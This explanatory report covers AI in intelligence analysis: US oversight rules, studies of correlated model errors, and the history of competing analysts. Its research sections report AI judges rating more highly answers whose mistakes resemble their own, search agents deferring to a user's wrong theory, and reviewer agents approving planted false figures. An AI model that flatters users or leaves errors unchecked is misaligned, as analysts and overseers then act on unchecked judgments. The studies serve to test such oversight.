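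More recent statements are mostly about what agencies want to do with AI. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up work that now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, comes closer to describing current practice when he says the bureau is turning to AI to identify threats and act on them faster (CBS News, 2026, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*). None of these statements establishes which steps a model performs or who checks the result.

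In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who was using its Claude models to gather information on American naval forces. Schuler reports that Claude helped build a program that identified and tracked naval positions from public information. The material it produced included identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, searches for commercial satellite images, information about military personnel and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The actor also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. One family of models therefore helped with both collection and analysis, while a person decided what to look for. Anthropic could describe the operation in detail because it supplied the models. Intelligence services worry about the same exposure with commercial clouds.

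Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help collect information and sort the results, while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and supporting decisions. The analyst in the ship case did almost the reverse, giving the interpretation and writing to AI after people had supplied much of the evidence.

### The American rules

The 2004 law that created the Director of National Intelligence also required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. McMahon (2024) traces today's standards for analysts to that provision, which called for reports that are timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. ODNI's *ICD 203 Analytic Standards* (2015) turned these aims into five general standards and nine more specific ones for analysts' methods.

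A companion directive, ODNI's *ICD 206*, requires the analytic reports it applies to to include a numbered endnote for each direct citation of a source, along with information that helps readers judge the sourcing. In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, which also covers services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. Endnotes would help a reader trace the claims in an AI-written report, but they would not show the 230 passages that the ranking program left out. A model can also cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support.

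The main rule on AI itself is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed in January 2025. It has several requirements that bear on joined roles:

- Intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
- Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject what a system recommends.
- People who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told, for example through a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.
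- Agencies must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Agencies must audit their systems periodically, and staff must be able to verify the results.

The directive also requires agencies to track the provenance of AI, meaning the history of the model, in a central register. Knowing which model wrote a report is useful, but it doesn't show where a particular claim came from. The directive's policy section sets no limit on how many roles one system may perform. An agency could let an agent search, interpret and judge in a single run and still comply with the rules above, as long as it labelled the output, kept the records and left a person responsible.

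The directive's labeling rule might have helped in the ship case. According to CNN's sources, officials learned only when they looked into the report that AI had helped produce it, which suggests that any label was missing or easy to overlook. But the directive may not have applied. It covers the 18 members of the intelligence community, which do not include Special Operations Command, and any other body that the president or the director designates. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI that an agency has not modified. That exemption requires lawful use, so it would not cover an analyst who pasted classified intercepts into a public chatbot.

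The Pentagon's own principles, which apply more clearly to a military command, require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to use appropriate judgment. CNN found no single standard for verification, which suggests that the principles had not yet become a common procedure.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 has made the rules less certain. It rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its guidance, which had supplied the restrictions and minimum safeguards that ICD 505 told intelligence agencies to adopt. This removed the basis for the required safeguards, but not for the requirements on labels, traceability and personal responsibility, which appear in the directive's own text. The White House gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, and another month to submit standard methods for testing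 those systems.

The memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to rights and privacy. That dispute is mostly about surveillance and the pace of adoption. The memorandum calls for reliable systems and for agencies to test them, but like ICD 505, it does not address whether the system that selects the evidence should also judge it.

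Exceptions can weaken rules of this kind. ICD 505 lets an intelligence agency waive the minimum safeguards for itself, although it normally has to tell the community's chief AI officer within three days. The Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence office, went further in an AI policy that became public in October 2026. Its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the policy, including the bans on particular uses. This provision alarmed the experts cited by Wilkinson (2026) in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

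## Do AI models share their mistakes, and do human reviewers catch them?

An agency can guard against a model's mistakes by asking a second model or having a person check the work. A second model helps only if it tends to make mistakes on different cases, and a person helps only if they notice the error. Researchers have measured how often each happens, mostly with exam questions, forecasts and pictures of aircraft, and hardly ever with intelligence reports.

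### When two models are both wrong

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the first dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

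Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by guessing at random, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more wrong answers, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a measure they call CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

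CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, by chance both would be right on 81 percent and share a wrong answer on about 0.3 percent, for an expected agreement of 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Unrelated models score 0 and identical models score 1. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that narrowly choose different answers still count as similar.

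Goel and colleagues sorted 130 openly available models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they are several generations old.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in somewhat newer models. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. However, the answer counted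 as right was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore only mean that the models read English a little differently from most of those people.

### Forecasts and a vote on Colombian law

Forecasting is closer to threat assessment, because nobody knows the answer at the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a 2025 test of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out 154 questions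 whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the correlation.

Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters each give a coup a 10 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same large amount, even if their estimates were sensible and independent. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from a 2014 paper and therefore from different questions. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

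Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while the majority vote scored 0.843. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

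Majority voting beat eleven of the fifteen models and scored about ten points above their average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that it does not help. It would have helped anyone who did not know beforehand which model was best. The vote also gave every model equal weight, although their scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 scored between 0.85 and 0.87, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 came in the middle, and Amazon's Nova Lite and a 2024 version of Cohere's Command R scored below 0.6. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document that nobody had given the models, or on a court ruling from after their training.

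### Can accuracy make up for shared errors?

Models that rarely make mistakes will rarely all be wrong at once, even if they make the same ones. An agency might therefore do better with three excellent models that share their mistakes than with five mediocre models that don't.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are much newer than most models in these studies, to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Votes from five small models that anyone can download provided about as much as 2.8, because their errors were less correlated. But the three leading models' combined vote was still much more accurate than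 the five small models' vote.

If two models each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The fourth column below shows this chance, calculated from the measured averages.

| Test and models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Chance that two models both err | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 93.3% |
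| RewardBench, five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 70.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, three leading models | 71% | 0.60 | 21% | 68.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, five small models | 65% | 0.29 | 19% | 69.0% |

On RewardBench, the leading models' higher accuracy easily outweighed the correlation between their errors. On 300 pairs from the other dataset, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and their shared errors cancelled that advantage. The leading models' combined vote was less accurate there than the same models were individually, on average.

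So the argument for accuracy holds only where models are very good at the task. It is hard to tell whether they are very good at threat assessment, because measuring a model's accuracy takes hundreds of cases with known answers, and agencies seldom find out the truth about that many threats.

### When a model judges its own work

An agency may also have a model check a draft that the same model wrote. The model may favour its own output, a tendency researchers call self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites several studies that found it. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own text highly because the text really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

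Goel and colleagues reduced this problem by using questions with known answers. Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as right, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. These judges also date from about 2024.

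Kim and colleagues explain that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It also marks down a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. Even a judge from another company can therefore approve a mistake if its training left the same gap.

### Searching for what the user already believes

An AI agent that starts with a theory could steer its searches towards confirming it, much as KGB headquarters steered its stations. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies language models that must propose a rule, choose tests for it and revise it, and finds this bias in their choice of tests. Xiao and Yu tested agents that had to search for documents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026).

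Xiao and Yu built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and some a wrong one. An agent could make up to eight calls to a search tool and a document reader before answering. In one version, it received only the question, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In another, the user added a wrong name and wrote, "I'm not sure — can you check?" Nine models were each tested in about 200 worlds. A tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to compare.

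| Model | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Searches turned up much less opposing evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Searches turned up much less opposing evidence |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Opposing evidence appeared in the results, but the agent opened it less often |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | Many wrong answers even after opening opposing evidence |
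| GLM-5 | 21.2 | Many wrong answers even after opening opposing evidence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | Many wrong answers even after opening opposing evidence |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

The bias therefore varies between language models. Some lost nearly half their accuracy because of one mistaken sentence from the user, and others lost none. General ability does not seem to explain the difference, since Sol is OpenAI's strong version of GPT-5.6 and Luna is its fast version. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) examined fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressured in one direction.

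Two features of the experiment make the cause of the result uncertain. The search tool matched words, so a query that repeated the wrong name brought up documents about that name, whether or not the model was biased toward the theory. The user also supplied the wrong name, so the model may have been deferring to the user. When the agents stated a first guess of their own, the effects were smaller and less consistent. In an intelligence agency, the wording of the question would therefore be especially important, since an official who asks for evidence that a ship carries weapons has already supplied the theory.

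Xiao and Yu also gave agents a record of ten earlier steps in a wrong direction. Without any record, Qwen3-Next always moved to a better line of search. With an irrelevant record of the same length, it did so 87 percent of the time, and with the misleading record, only 23.5 percent. Seven other models showed smaller effects, between 3.6 and 17.4 points. Presenting the record as another assistant's work instead of the agent's own made no detectable difference. A second agent that takes over a half-finished investigation may therefore not bring a fresh look if it also receives the first agent's record.

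Instructions to look for contrary evidence raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points. With the same instructions, MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### What happens to a wrong figure

Once a mistake has entered a pipeline, later steps can remove it, repeat it or build on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent took figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned these into prose and the fourth reviewed it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text.

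In one example, the first agent reports Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3 percent, and the writer attributes that rise to supply-chain trouble. The reviewer has no filings to check the figure against and approves the reasoning. By then, a reader would have to work backward from the percentage to find the mistake.

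A separate model, GPT-4o, checked for suspicious claims after each stage, also without access to the filings. It flagged 72 percent of the planted errors after the first stage and 51 percent after the last. Some of this drop may be harmless, because a figure the writer leaves out can no longer mislead anyone. But in a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles, 60.7 percent of the false figures remained in the final report.

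Singh and Pawar then added a program that compared the numbers with the correct ones. It left 58.4 percent of the errors in place when used only at the end, and 16.2 percent when used after every handover. The test favoured checking after every handover, though, because the final check could flag an error but not correct it, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. Both models are also old, and the program had the correct numbers to compare against, which an agency might have for a ship's tonnage but not for its owner's intentions.

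The spread of errors may at least be predictable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their inputs, and used this to predict how badly errors would affect whole systems. Across three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the agents, the predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ones.

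A little evidence comes from security work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real computer-security incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and were more readable and consistent.

### Do people notice?

Reviewers can rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion). Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

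Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely on AI advice too much or too little. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

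In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and give a first answer. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and how well tested its source was described as being.

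In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all trials in these rounds, and conclude that this aversion was much more common than switching to wrong advice.

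The 45 percent figure is doubtful because it may include many people whose first answer was correct and already agreed with the AI. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the 516 cadet trials nearly match the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice.

The experiment gives some reason to think training helps, though the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. Neither group deferred noticeably more to an AI system than to a human analyst. The cadets, but not the public, were more willing to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing.

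A real reviewer would usually have more than ten seconds, but would also face a harder problem than comparing wing shapes. The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. This gap matters for intelligence because Dayan made this kind of mistake in 1973, when he took silence on the Egyptian lines as reassurance.

Better models could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This weakens the argument that accuracy makes up for shared mistakes, at least where a person is supposed to catch the remaining ones.

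In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), people who monitor computer networks for intrusions ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than hallucination. The ranking reflects their opinions, not measured errors. The study proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, some with AI and some without.

### Have model errors spread to human forecasters?

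If analysts everywhere consult the same few models, they could start to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the human forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would have predicted. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro accounted for that, no clear influence from the models remained.

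The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasts used to represent AI influence came from models that did not yet exist in February 2023. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them. An inexperienced analyst with a deadline might be more likely to copy a model.

Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to prove much, and the pattern disappeared in questions that closed later. But if models learn common human misjudgments from human writing, a reviewer may make the same mistake as a model without having relied on the model.

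### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given the same threats to two AI systems, one that combines collection and judgment and one that separates them, and compared their assessments.

The closest experiment may be a preliminary one in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026). Language models suggested possible terrorist activities from ten documents, either all at once or in fixed steps. The researchers supplied the documents, so the models did no collection. *Before the Action* (2026) compares single-pass answers from 15 models on 988 cases with answers that use structured techniques from intelligence analysis, but the same model chooses and applies the techniques.

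Outside threat assessment, *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) tested pipelines of agents with separate roles on reasoning problems. Pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than a competent single model. Structured handovers with clear accountability improved accuracy, and the strong pipelines equalled or beat the weaker single models. Most failures that later agents could not repair began with a bad plan from the first agent, and dividing the work helped little when the others followed that plan.

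One comparison by Xiao and Yu comes close to separating collection from judgment. When agents had to search, placing a document for the wrong answer above one for the right answer increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of ten models. When the models were given all the relevant documents and did no searching, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. A model that is given all the evidence may therefore be harder to mislead than one that gathers its own. But the models that did no searching also had the full text of every document and no limit on how many they could open, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating collection from judgment.

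## Have competing analysts improved intelligence judgments?

Governments had analysts compete long before AI models could, and enough time has passed to check how some of those trials turned out. In competing analysis, separate teams judge the same question and the decision-maker sees where they disagree. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment. At first sight, the results are not encouraging. The best-known American panel had excellent access but was wrong about most of what it said. Israel's devil's advocate was broadly right in September 2023 but had no effect.

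### Team B

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed, with some reason, that the official estimates underrated Soviet nuclear forces. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* recounts that a 1966 estimate forecast 800 to 1,200 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, when the true figure was about 1,600. In August 1975 the board asked President Ford to let outsiders judge the same data. William Colby, who ran the CIA, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it the next year.

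One outside panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, a second studied air defences, and a third studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Most people mean the third panel when they say "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led its ten members, who included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Paul Wolfowitz of the arms control agency.

The panel's own report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says its members came from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They were asked to decide whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more dangerous than the estimates indicated, but not whether the aims were less dangerous. Who picked the members is still disputed. Pipes (1986) wrote in *Team B* that he chose them all himself, with Bush's approval, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's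 *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reported that members of the advisory board took an active part.

The panel had access that many outside critics lack. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), members could ask for more documents and arrange meetings with government specialists. But they had only twelve weeks, which their own report called insufficient.

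The panel's main criticism was that the official estimators assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It argued that the estimators relied on what satellites and other sensors could measure and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about war. This was a fair warning, and Aman might have benefited from a similar one about Egypt in 1973. But the panel went much further, concluding that the Soviet leaders were determined to gain nuclear superiority, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might become much more aggressive within ten years.

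Garthoff compared the panel's more specific claims with what happened:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Possible conversion to intercontinental range was a "serious concern" | No conversions |
| Military spending | A growing build-up, unrestrained by the civilian economy | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

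Garthoff had drafted estimates for the CIA and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, so he was not a neutral judge. But the bomber count does not depend on his opinions, and neither does the report's reasoning about submarine detection. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and the panel treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Analysts made the same mistake about Iraq a generation later.

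The official estimates were also inaccurate. Garthoff writes that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B was therefore pushing the estimators towards an error they were already making.

The panel on missile accuracy is a more instructive case, because the Senate committee thought the technical panels had worked well. The two sides had listened to each other, and the outsiders "clearly made a constructive contribution". The committee could not check the result, but historians now can. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half of its warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. Before 1976 American intelligence put the figure for the new Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. After Team B challenged this, estimates generally used about 400. *The Window of Vulnerability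 That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that the real figure was 650 to 700 metres. If the outsiders' arguments caused the revision, a civil and well-informed debate moved the estimate further from the truth.

The change was small, and Podvig thinks it mattered only in combination with other misjudgments. Garthoff attributes the larger overestimates of the late 1970s to how analysts read new missile tests, and thinks Team B had little effect, good or bad. Pipes claimed much more influence for the panel, writing that it had strengthened a minority view inside the agencies and permanently changed how they prepared estimates.

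The Senate committee supported outside review in principle but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" Team B's conclusions about Soviet aims. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. It did not try to decide which side was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sympathised with Team B, objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. His objection was sound, but later evidence did not favour Team B.

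### A unit whose job is to disagree

The United States had considered a milder remedy before Team B. Three weeks after the 1973 war began, Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger that analysis needed some automatic challenge to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes what followed. In January 1974 Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who later joined Team B, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham's office then spent most of a year on a proposal and interviewed the managers who would have to work under it.

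Most of them disliked it and preferred that analysts argue out their differences while drafting. Some thought that a person playing a role would drift towards extreme positions, since everyone would know it was a role. One official asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with an opposing view that its own writers had no reason to believe. According to the study, managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. The agencies never adopted a formal system.

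After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, created a small office that Israelis call Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "on the contrary". *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), written by a former head of Aman's research division, describes how the office works. It criticises the research division's papers and writes papers arguing against them. It also examines sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expects. Its memos go straight to Aman's director and to the main decision-makers, so the research division cannot block them.

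The head of the office used these powers repeatedly in September 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report based on a letter he wrote that December. On 21 and 26 September he sent out papers disputing the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He made the same case at Aman's annual strategic review on the 26th and at a weekly discussion before Aman's director the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

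He wrote the letter after the attack and had an interest in how it looked, but dated papers that went to so many people would be hard to invent. The papers predicted a confrontation, which could have meant another exchange of rockets. The reasons he quotes from them are about regional politics and don't include the captured attack plan or the training exercises that matched it.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, known as "V", did have that evidence. In an email quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, V warned the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza and other senior intelligence officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. V sent the email in late September or early October, within a few weeks of another person presenting a general argument to the country's leaders. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone connected that argument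 with V's evidence.

The office had also shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. A few people who must contest assessments on every front can't know Gaza as well as the analysts they criticise. Their readers also know that their job is to object. There is no public record of how often the office's earlier warnings were right, so we can't say how seriously its readers should have taken it.

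### The Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell in the days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He wanted a few analysts to write short, speculative papers that would unsettle senior officials. Marchio sees the Red Cell as a descendant of the failed effort of the 1970s.

Unlike Team B, the CIA's Red Cell seldom re-judges an estimate. Two of its papers became public through WikiLeaks in 2010. One considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other looked at how to keep up French and German support for the war in Afghanistan. Papers like these can help readers imagine more possibilities, but they make few predictions that could later be checked, so the cell's public record isn't enough to tell whether it has made the CIA more accurate. The cell had existed for a year when the intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's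 weapons in 2002.

### Playing the part and meaning it

Unlike historical cases, laboratory experiments can compare groups with and without a dissenter. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled the results of earlier experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Some groups received a single expert recommendation, some received the recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique, and some received two opposing plans with opposite assumptions. Groups that heard the critique made better decisions than those that heard only the expert. Groups that received two plans had no clear advantage over those that heard only the expert.

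Assigned criticism therefore seems to be better than none, but it may be worse than sincere dissent. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who privately held the view he had been told to argue, one who held the opposite view, and one whose own view the group did not know. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did. In a companion study, the same researchers and a colleague found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

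The managers interviewed in 1974 had suspected something similar. But these groups met briefly, and the researchers counted and rated ideas rather than testing forecasts. A professional advocate with months to study a subject might persuade colleagues better than a volunteer reading out a part. The head of the Israeli office seems to have believed his own warning, but it had no effect.

### Teaching analysts to compete with themselves

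Reorganizing analysts may not help much if the trouble lies in how they think. Cooper (2005) argued in *Curing Analytic Pathologies*, a study published by the CIA, that the serious failures came from bad habits inside the agencies and that structural changes were unlikely to cure them. American and British services have long taught methods meant to correct such habits.

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. The analyst is supposed to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. In the cargo case, the photograph of blue drums fits both dye and a blister agent, so it should not count towards either.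 The buyer has no dye works, which fits a blister agent much better than dye.

The method has done poorly in tests, although it is sensible in theory. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or to work as they liked on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

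A related paper, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), looked at the probabilities analysts gave that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes. Analysts who used the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent.

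The tribe problem gave analysts all the figures they needed, which real cases don't, and Heuer's method may be more useful when the hard part is thinking of possible explanations. Still, the averaging result is some evidence for having several people judge separately, and it suggests that agencies could gain more by combining the judgments they already have than by making each analyst fill in a table.

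### Why one investigator stops halfway

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole offered a different argument for rivalry. They assumed that investigators can be fair, and asked what happens when an employer can reward them only for the decision that follows their work. Intelligence officers don't usually earn bonuses, but reports that change policy get noticed and help careers.

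Suppose a minister must decide whether to tighten the watch on a port, relax it or leave it alone. There may be solid evidence for tightening, for relaxing, for both or for neither. If the minister sees evidence on only one side, he changes the policy in that direction. Otherwise he leaves it alone. Searching one side takes an investigator one unit of effort and turns up evidence 40 percent of the time, regardless of the result on the other side. The minister can't see how hard the investigator looked.

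Paying the investigator when the policy stays the same would reward doing nothing, so the minister pays a bonus when it changes.

| What the investigator searches | Effort | Chance that the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0 | 0% |
| One side | 1 | 40% |
| Both sides | 2 | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% |

The second search raises the chance of a bonus by only 8 percentage points, because what it finds often cancels what the first search found. The investigator therefore searches only one side unless the bonus is at least 1/0.08, or 12.5 units. At that bonus, the minister pays an average of 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units for work that costs 2.

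The minister could instead hire two advocates and pay each only if the policy moves in that advocate's direction. An advocate who searches wins if he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of the time. One who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.2 units, is enough to make both search. The minister then pays an average of 2 units in total and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

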